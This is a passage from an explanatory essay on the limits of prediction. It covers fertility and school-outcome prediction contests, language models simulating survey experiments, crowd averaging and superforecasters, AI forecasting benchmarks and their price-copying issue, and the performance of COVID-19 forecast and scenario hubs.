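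*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Dutch contest that compared register data with survey data. In it, 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one version of the task, they could train their models on register data for about 4 million people. In the other, the training data included known outcomes for only 987 people, but they came from a survey that had asked whether and when people intended to have children.

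The organisers used a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) and recall (the share of people who had a child whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best register model had a precision of 55 percent and a recall of 64 percent, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 66 percent, for an F1 of 0.76. A regression on people's stated intentions alone scored 0.64, and most survey entries did not beat it. Part of the survey model's lead arose because births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

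More people in the registers would not have helped much, since the best register model gained little beyond about 100,000 training cases. Two newer methods, a fine-tuned version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model, each scored 0.57, slightly below an ordinary method based on decision trees. Combining the best models brought no improvement, probably because they tended to fail on the same people. All five top register models missed the same 21 percent of those who had a child. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model was more useful, raising its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

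Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from biological chance. They simulated a population in which couples who want a child soon all start trying immediately, and nobody changes their mind. Chance determines how fertile each person is, when they conceive, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. A model given each person's age, their intentions and whether they had a partner would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

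Chance therefore seems to rule out perfect prediction, but the best survey model's score of 0.76 leaves room for improvement. It is hard to say how much. The test covered only 395 people, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83, which overlaps with the range for the lowest estimate of the ceiling (0.81 to 0.92). Better medical data might explain some of what the simulation treats as chance, which would raise the ceiling, but real couples postpone having children or separate, which would lower it.

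The Dutch result shows that asking one good question can improve predictions more than adding millions of people to the data. It is less clear what question would do the same for a child's grades. Adults who intend to have a baby can act on that intention, but few nine-year-olds have a comparable plan for how they will do at school six years later.

Cantrell and colleagues have not yet tried newer methods, such as the model TabPFN, on the American data either. TabPFN's developers trained it in advance on many different data tables so that it could make predictions from small samples. It might do better with 2,121 families than the methods in the Challenge, but it could not recover facts that the survey never recorded.

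### Group averages and experiments

A group's average can be predictable even when its members' individual outcomes are not. If one child's grades typically differ from the average by 0.7, the average for 400 children picked at random will typically be within 0.035 of the average for all children. This is why Lundberg and colleagues do not think the difficulty of predicting individual outcomes directly threatens the work of the many social scientists who study differences between groups.

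In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others read a different message or none, and everyone answers the same question. The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. In 2026 the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a language model could predict many such effects. They collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the messages and questions along with descriptions of hypothetical participants, and asked it to estimate how those people would respond. They then compared the simulated answers across groups to get each predicted effect.

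*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results GPT-4 could not have seen in training. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Correlations were lower in a second collection of very large studies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

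A model whose predictions correlate highly with the real effects can rank those effects well but still get their sizes wrong. According to the economist Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 14, compared with 2 for guessing the average effect each time, so R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6. Halving every prediction would fix this if the model exaggerated by the same factor in every experiment. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

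Averaging only partly explains why these experiments were easier to predict than children's lives. People in a survey experiment usually answer soon after reading the message, whereas the children's circumstances had six years to change, as Charles's did when he moved to the basement.

Language models have had less success with particular people. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which AI "digital twins" of real people failed to reproduce those people's views. Language models can also get groups wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. One possible reason is that a model gives every simulated member of a group the group's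 most typical answer. If 60 percent of a group supports a policy, a model that always gives the likelier answer will put support at 100 percent.

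## World events: forecasting tournaments and averaged judgements

Governments and investors often need to predict a single event, such as whether a particular war will start, and don't have hundreds of similar wars whose average they could predict instead. They can ask many people about the event and average the answers. This average is at least as accurate as the individual answers are on average, though the best individual answer may be more accurate. Adding more people soon stops helping if everyone makes the same mistake.

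### The crowd-error identity

Suppose three people guess how many seats a party will win in an election. They guess 90, 102 and 120, which average 104, and the party wins 100.

| | Guess | Squared distance from the result (100) | Squared distance from the average guess (104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 100 | 196 |
| Ben | 102 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 120 | 400 | 256 |
| Average | 104 | 168 | 152 |

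The average guess has a squared error of (104 − 100)² = 16, which is exactly 168 − 152. The same relation holds for any set of guesses:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and their own average. To prove it, let x be one person's guess, m the average guess and t the truth. Then x − t = (x − m) + (m − t), and squaring both sides gives

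(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Averaging this over everyone removes the middle term, because the guesses above m cancel out those below it. The average individual error therefore equals diversity plus crowd error.

Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, and it is smaller whenever any two members disagree. The Brier score is also a squared error, so the same holds for averaged probabilities.

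This result does not guarantee that the average is a good forecast, because it also holds for badly informed people. Ben beat the crowd with a squared error of only 4, but nobody could have known beforehand that he would. Inviting people who guess wildly just to increase diversity does not help either, because their guesses also raise the average individual error.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

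How much a crowd gains depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each person's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

As with the correlated coin tosses described earlier, only the second part shrinks as n grows. If σ is 10 seats and ρ is 0.3, one person's error has a variance of 100. The error of the average has a variance of 37 for ten people and 30.7 for a hundred, and it can't fall below 30 however many people are added. Averaging an unlimited number of these people would be only about as accurate as averaging three whose errors were independent.

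People's errors are correlated because they read the same news and trust the same polls. If everyone relies on a poll that overstates a party's result by 8 seats, the average guess will also be about 8 seats too high, however many people take part. To reduce that error, the organisers would have to find people who use different information.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing how well experts predict world events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They made about 28,000 forecasts, in most cases by giving the probabilities of three outcomes: no change, more of something (such as economic growth) or less of it.

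On average, the experts did about as well as someone who always gives each outcome a probability of one third. They did worse than simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, and much worse than formal statistical models. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields.

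Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialism. Foxes may have been more accurate because they weighed several views whose errors partly cancelled, as individual errors do when a crowd's judgements are averaged.

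### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament to find better ways of forecasting. Five university-based teams gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before a certain date. Most of the roughly 500 questions were about events less than a year away. The teams' forecasts were compared with the average forecast of a control group.

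Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other four teams.

Mellers and Tetlock also used the project to run experiments. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them about an hour of training in probability. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent, depending on the year. In the first year, teams were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals.

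After each year, the project took the most accurate 2 percent or so of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70 percent kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Some superforecasters now work for Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and owns the trademark "Superforecaster".

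The project combined its volunteers' forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested such methods using 261 questions and more than 2,400 people. Some people stated probabilities, while others traded in a prediction market, where a contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36 percent. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate once the researchers weighted those probabilities by each person's record, favoured recent ones and corrected the averages for excessive caution.

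### Why averages are too cautious

Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and two forecasters each find a different clue that by itself raises the chance to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. If the clues are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, get 49 to 9, and forecast 84 percent. But each forecaster knows only one clue and forecasts 70 percent, so the average of their forecasts is also 70 percent.

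The project corrected for this by pushing averages towards 0 or 1, which is called extremising. One common formula turns an average p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is a number above 1 that researchers choose by testing it on past questions. With a = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, the right answer for the two clues.

In that example, extremising reduces the expected Brier score from 0.152 to 0.131. But if both forecasters had found the same clue, 70 percent would have been the correct forecast, and extremising would raise the expected score from 0.210 to 0.231. Tetlock and Gardner report that the method helped less with teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew.

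In 2022, the research firm Arb reviewed the evidence for the common claim that superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. It found that the comparison was between the project's best combined forecasts and a prediction market used by analysts. Part of the difference may therefore come from the better method of combining forecasts.

### How accuracy falls with time

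The experts in Tetlock's early research were not much better than chance at forecasting five years ahead. Superforecasters extended the forecast horizon, though only within the year or so that the tournament tested. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before.

Some events can be predicted further ahead than others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues re-examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. One reason may be that a weapons programme takes many years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, whereas a state can break up suddenly.

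Some of the error that Tetlock found in 2005 clearly came from practical limits, since training, teamwork and better averaging all improved accuracy without giving forecasters any secret information. It is much harder to say how much of the remaining error is intrinsic, because researchers cannot rerun world history.

### Seeing other people's answers

The success of teams is surprising because people who talk to one another may come to make the same mistakes. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment that shows this danger. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, the students saw the average of the others' answers, all of the others' answers, or nothing.

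When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The range of answers sometimes narrowed so far that the truth lay near its edge or outside it. The students nevertheless grew more confident in their answers.

In the election example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo each move halfway towards the average of 104, their new guesses are 97, 103 and 112. The crowd's squared error is still 16, but diversity has fallen from 152 to 38. If they move halfway again, their guesses are 100.5, 103.5 and 108, so the true figure of 100 is now outside their range. Anyone who judged the uncertainty by how much the three disagreed would underestimate it.

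However, the average individual error also fell, from 168 to 54 after the first move. This follows from the identity, because the crowd's error stayed the same while diversity fell. The psychologist Simon Farrell replied to Lorenz and colleagues that seeing other answers helps the members of a crowd, even if it may not help the crowd as a whole.

Influence can also make a group's average more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that this happened when everyone had equal influence, because the people furthest from the truth tended to revise their answers the most. When one person was much more influential than the rest, the average could move towards that person's mistake. Lorenz's students saw only numbers, whereas the Good Judgment Project's teams also exchanged reasons and news, which can add information.

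### Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market can always see everyone else's combined answer, which is the price. They make money only by correcting it, so they have a reason not to copy it. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on three markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subject areas and looked from hours to years ahead. On average the forecasts were good, in that events given a p percent chance happened about p percent of the time.

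This shows good calibration but not necessarily skill, and it may hide errors that cancel out. *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew news article about the same research, reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. Thousands of traders shared these errors, and a larger crowd of similar traders would probably repeat them.

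Superforecasters can sometimes beat a prediction market, though the evidence often comes from small samples. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts from the day before the election for 16 US races. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting had not finished. A Republican win there would have widened the gap.

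Five races (Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Ohio and South Carolina) account for all of that gap. In each, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A national swing affects all races held on the same night, so the result may reflect one good judgement about the Democrats' chances rather than five separate ones. Good Judgment also scored its own forecasts.

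### AI systems and superforecasters

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve of them on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and gave each one summaries of recent news. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 had scored about 0.20 in an earlier study, though on different questions. All twelve models were still significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Lu extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would catch up before May 2027.

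The best-known comparison of language models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are all about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program generates the other half from databases, with questions such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. In late 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters above every model.

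By July 2026, the best AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, Cassi AI's, was statistically level with them. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters, but the equivalent figure for them was about 15 percent. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

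Like a crowd forecast, Cassi's system draws on several judgements. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

A statistical tie doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. The superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024, and they had answered different questions from the AI systems, so the Institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledged that this comparison becomes less reliable over time and promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

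### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old results from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that these people had to answer many questions in little time, and that only about eight answered each one. The company normally uses at least 16 forecasters per question, who can discuss it and revise their answers.

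Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but experiments from its own project support the point about teamwork. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 article made the opposite complaint, that the comparison is unfair to AI because it compares one model with the median of a crowd of people. That complaint applies less to a system like Cassi's, which already combines several models.

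The company also doubts that the questions test judgement. It says some supposed market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are about statistics that anyone can look up, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. Most ForecastBench questions that have resolved so far also had short time horizons, so the AI systems' results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, where Tetlock's experts did worst.

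### Forecasting or copying the price

Good Judgment also objects that an AI system can score well by copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows the forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and for 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the price it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates the score that such copying would produce. The benchmark's market scores run from 0 to 100, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of about 50. Someone who repeated the market price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a copier would have.

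Many models would have scored higher if they had copied the price more closely. The Institute runs some standard models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50 percent every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by giving the price unchanged as their forecast.

Dominus then tested 527 entrants individually against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. About 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two should still appear to have one by chance, and two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

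Cassi and the superforecasters may still have a real advantage. Other people had named both as leading forecasters before Dominus ran the test, so they were not just the luckiest of 527. Tested on their own, both beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), although the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions. The test used the market's price on the day forecasts were due, which was harder to beat than the price entrants saw because it was ten days newer and slightly more accurate.

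The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some of their written explanations mention them, so any objection about copying applies to them as well as to the AI systems. The shared prices also make the tie between these two very different kinds of forecaster weaker evidence that they are close to a ceiling on accuracy, because their scores would have been similar anyway.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on forecasting US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

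Some people who build AI forecasters say their systems beat markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believed him. The claim could be true even if no entrant clearly beats the market on ForecastBench, because a trader can choose to bet only on the questions where the price looks most wrong, while a ForecastBench entrant has to answer nearly all of them. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference, so reported successes may not be typical.

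### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting systems, or bots, with people who answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids an outdated human baseline. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts to prevent the bots from copying them. It chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

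For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, gives these averages:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
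| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave an outcome a 60 percent chance, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it 49 percent, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 59.8 percent. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935), so Good Judgment's statement in July that Metaculus's professionals had led in every tournament "by a large margin" is no longer true.

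People still had an advantage as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of the ten did. Since the two teams scored nearly the same, the bots must have gained more from being combined than the professionals did. The identity suggests that a team whose members make larger errors can catch up if they also disagree more, though it applies only loosely here because Metaculus uses medians and a different score.

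Results from Metaculus's public competitions also suggest that the best bots are close to the best people. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a fairly simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That is in the top 3 percent, but many entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

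More specialised bots have done better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring cup. In August, partway through the summer cup, bots held five of the top ten places.

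Many successful bots use methods similar to those of the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners average several forecasts and then adjust the result for calibration. They also set a minimum and maximum probability, which protects them under a logarithmic score, where giving 0.1 percent to something that then happens brings a very large penalty. Winning bots used about 1.7 sources of information on average, compared with 1.0 for the others.

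Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26.

The formula for correlated errors does not predict this decline because it assumes that all forecasters are equally good. Under that assumption, a larger crowd may stop improving but never gets worse. The weaker bots added larger errors, and many of those errors were probably shared. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 bots with the same prompt, and many bots use the same few language models and news services. Metaculus suggests that developers might do better by looking for strong bots with complementary skills, including some that do poorly overall but are very good at one kind of question.

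## COVID-19: averaged models and people who react

An epidemic is harder to forecast than the weather in one respect, because people's reactions change its course. When hospitals fill up, people see fewer friends and governments close schools, which slows the virus's spread. A published forecast can have the same effect before hospitals fill up.

### How small changes in contact add up

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If there are C₀ new cases now and R stays constant, the number of new cases n generations of infection later is

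C₀ × Rⁿ.

Suppose each generation takes five days and the current one has 1,000 cases.

| R | Cases after 6 generations (30 days) | Cases after 12 generations (60 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 531 | 282 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,772 | 3,138 |
| 1.2 | 2,986 | 8,916 |

If people cut their contacts by a quarter and R falls in proportion, from 1.2 to 0.9, there will be 282 cases after 60 days instead of 8,916.

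An error in the starting count matters less than an error in R. With 1,100 cases at the start rather than 1,000, every figure in the table would be 10 percent higher. But a forecaster who puts R 10 percent too high will overestimate cases by 77 percent after six generations and by 214 percent after twelve. To predict an epidemic a month or two ahead, forecasters therefore need to know what R will be in the coming weeks, which depends on the virus, on immunity and on what people decide to do.

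### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a health agency expects R to stay at 1.2 and forecasts that cases will rise from 1,000 to about 3,000 in 30 days. Alarmed readers cut their contacts by a sixth, R falls to 1, and cases stay at 1,000. This self-defeating forecast was three times too high only because people acted on it, and they benefited from reading it.

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term in 1948, gave the example of a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In an epidemic, a forecast that masks will run out may lead people to hoard them and so cause the shortage.

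Forecasters can try to allow for the public's reaction. Suppose R would be 1.2 without a forecast, and every 1,000 cases in the published forecast lower it by 0.1. A forecast of 1,000 cases lowers R to 1.1 and 1,772 cases follow, while a forecast of 2,000 lowers R to 1 and only 1,000 follow. A forecast of 1,410 comes true, because it lowers R to 1.059, and 1.059⁶ × 1,000 is 1,410. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that the public's reaction has no sudden jumps.

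So public forecasts can in principle be accurate even when people react to them, but forecasters have to know how strong the reaction will be. There is little good data on this for COVID-19, because the disease, the news and government orders were all changing people's behaviour at the same time. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) lists this feedback among the difficulties of epidemic forecasting but does not measure it.

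### The US Forecast Hub

Cramer and colleagues evaluated the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 the Hub had collected forecasts from more than 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The evaluation covers 28 models that regularly forecast weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021, including the Hub's ensemble and two very simple models.

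Each team submitted 23 quantiles for every forecast. A quantile is a number that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, so a 90 percent quantile of 500 means a 90 percent chance of fewer than 500 deaths. The Hub combined the models' figures for each quantile into an ensemble, using the average at first and the median from late July 2020. If three models' 90 percent quantiles are 400, 500 and 1,500, the average is 800 but the median is 500, so one extreme forecast distorts the median less.

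Cramer and colleagues used the weighted interval score, which combines the scores for all of a model's ranges. Lower is better. For a range that should contain the result half the time, the score is the width of the range plus four times the distance by which the result misses it. A range of 400 to 600 deaths scores 200 if 550 people die, and 200 + 4 × 100 = 600 if 700 die. For a range that should contain the result 95 percent of the time, the multiplier is 40. The baseline was a forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with a range based on past weekly changes.

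The ensemble was the most accurate, with 39 percent less error than the baseline. The best individual model had 37 percent less, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be. Nine of the 28 models did no better than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location and to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. Yet it ranked first on individual forecasts less often than any other model, because it used the median of the models' forecasts and some model was usually closer to the truth.

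Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week level. The baseline's error grew even faster over the first month, so the best model's advantage over it increased, from 30 percent less error at one week to 43 percent less at four.

During the big waves, most models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging can't remove an error that the models share, as the formula for correlated errors shows.

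### Why the CDC stopped posting case forecasts

Forecasts of cases were much less reliable than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. At state level, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. The ensemble also beat it, but its ranges were far too narrow when cases were changing fast. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95 percent ranges for the states and territories contained the actual number of cases less than half the time, even one week ahead.

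The same thing happened in later waves, and in December 2021 the CDC stopped posting case forecasts. The last set, posted as the Omicron variant was spreading, had the worst scores of the whole period. In most places the number of cases fell outside the 95 percent range at every horizon.

The models were also poor at predicting turning points. Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Models forecast an increase most often for the peak weeks, when growth was about to stop. The baseline always forecasts no change, but it beat most models in the rising and falling phases because its ranges were wider. Cramer and colleagues note that judging models only on turning points would be unfair. A model that forecast a dramatic change every week would then look good, because its false alarms wouldn't count against it.

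Deaths were easier to forecast than cases partly because people usually test positive some time before they die. Nearly all the models of deaths used case reports, which gave early evidence of some of the deaths in the next few weeks. Case forecasters had no such early signal, which suggests that some of their error was a practical problem that earlier data could reduce. So far, internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts slightly, and studies of virus levels in wastewater have reached different conclusions about how much this data helps.

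### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models fitted to people's past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because people may behave differently under the new policy. In the 1960s many economists thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. But when people came to expect higher inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices. In the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

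The same can happen in an epidemic. Suppose that closing restaurants in the first wave lowered R by 0.3, partly because frightened people were staying at home anyway. A year later, people might respond to a second closure by eating at each other's homes, so that it lowers R by only 0.1. If R is 1.2 before the second closure, a model fitted to the first wave would predict that 1,000 cases will fall to 531 in 30 days, but they would rise to 1,772.

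Lucas wanted economists to model whatever stays the same when a policy changes, such as what people want and what they can afford. An epidemic model could similarly separate the biology of the virus from the choices people make. Of the 26 COVID-19 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period, and only one of those beat the baseline at both the state and national levels. Three models are too few to show whether the approach works, and a bad assumption about behaviour may make forecasts worse than they would be without one.

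The critique matters less for short forecasts, because policies and habits usually change little within a week. It also shows only that a relationship may stop holding, not how soon or how badly it might fail.

### Projections that begin with "if"

Many modellers respond to this problem by stating an assumption about behaviour, rather than forecasting it, and projecting what would follow. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor individuals did anything to slow the virus. A week later the government ordered a lockdown, and far fewer people died in that wave. Because the projection's condition never held, the actual number of deaths can neither confirm nor refute it.

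A second American hub produced such projections regularly. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, in which four to nine teams made projections 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two values for each of two uncertain factors. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less infectious variant.

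This hub pooled the models' probabilities instead of taking the median of their quantiles. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 800 to 900, the median gives a range of about 450 to 550, which is outside both projections. Pooling gives each of the original ranges half the probability, so the combined projection still shows that the models disagree. The hub also dropped the most extreme values.

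A projection can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model was. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues first checked the assumptions. The true value lay between the low and high assumptions for 14 of the 19 uncertain quantities they could check. But in half the rounds, a variant that nobody had allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the round, and made the remaining projections irrelevant.

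They then scored the scenarios closest to what happened, leaving out the weeks after such a variant took over. The ensemble's error was 39 to 58 percent lower than that of a no-change baseline, depending on whether it was projecting cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Its 95 percent ranges contained the result about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent for a typical single model. It was less accurate than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used newer data for most of the period. Like those forecasts, it was poor at anticipating growth; it identified only 24 percent of the increases.

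The projections missed the size and timing of the Delta wave, although they assumed roughly the right infectiousness for the variant. Howerton and colleagues think the likely causes include vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people changing their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. Projections for the first Omicron wave were much better. Early data from South Africa had shown what the variant was like, and people's behaviour was fairly stable that winter.

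The best argument for scenarios is that a decision often depends on the difference between them. Suppose a model projects 50,000 hospital admissions without a booster campaign and 40,000 with one. If both figures are 30 percent too high, the campaign would still prevent a fifth of admissions. Two rounds of projections helped the US government decide in 2022 to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages.

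However, only one scenario can happen, so comparing projections with events can't directly test the projected difference between two scenarios. Howerton and colleagues also lacked the data to check the scenarios' assumptions about distancing and similar measures. Their evaluation therefore gives more support to projections of what happens if a variant spreads than to projections of what happens if people act in a certain way.

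### Respiratory forecasts since the pandemic

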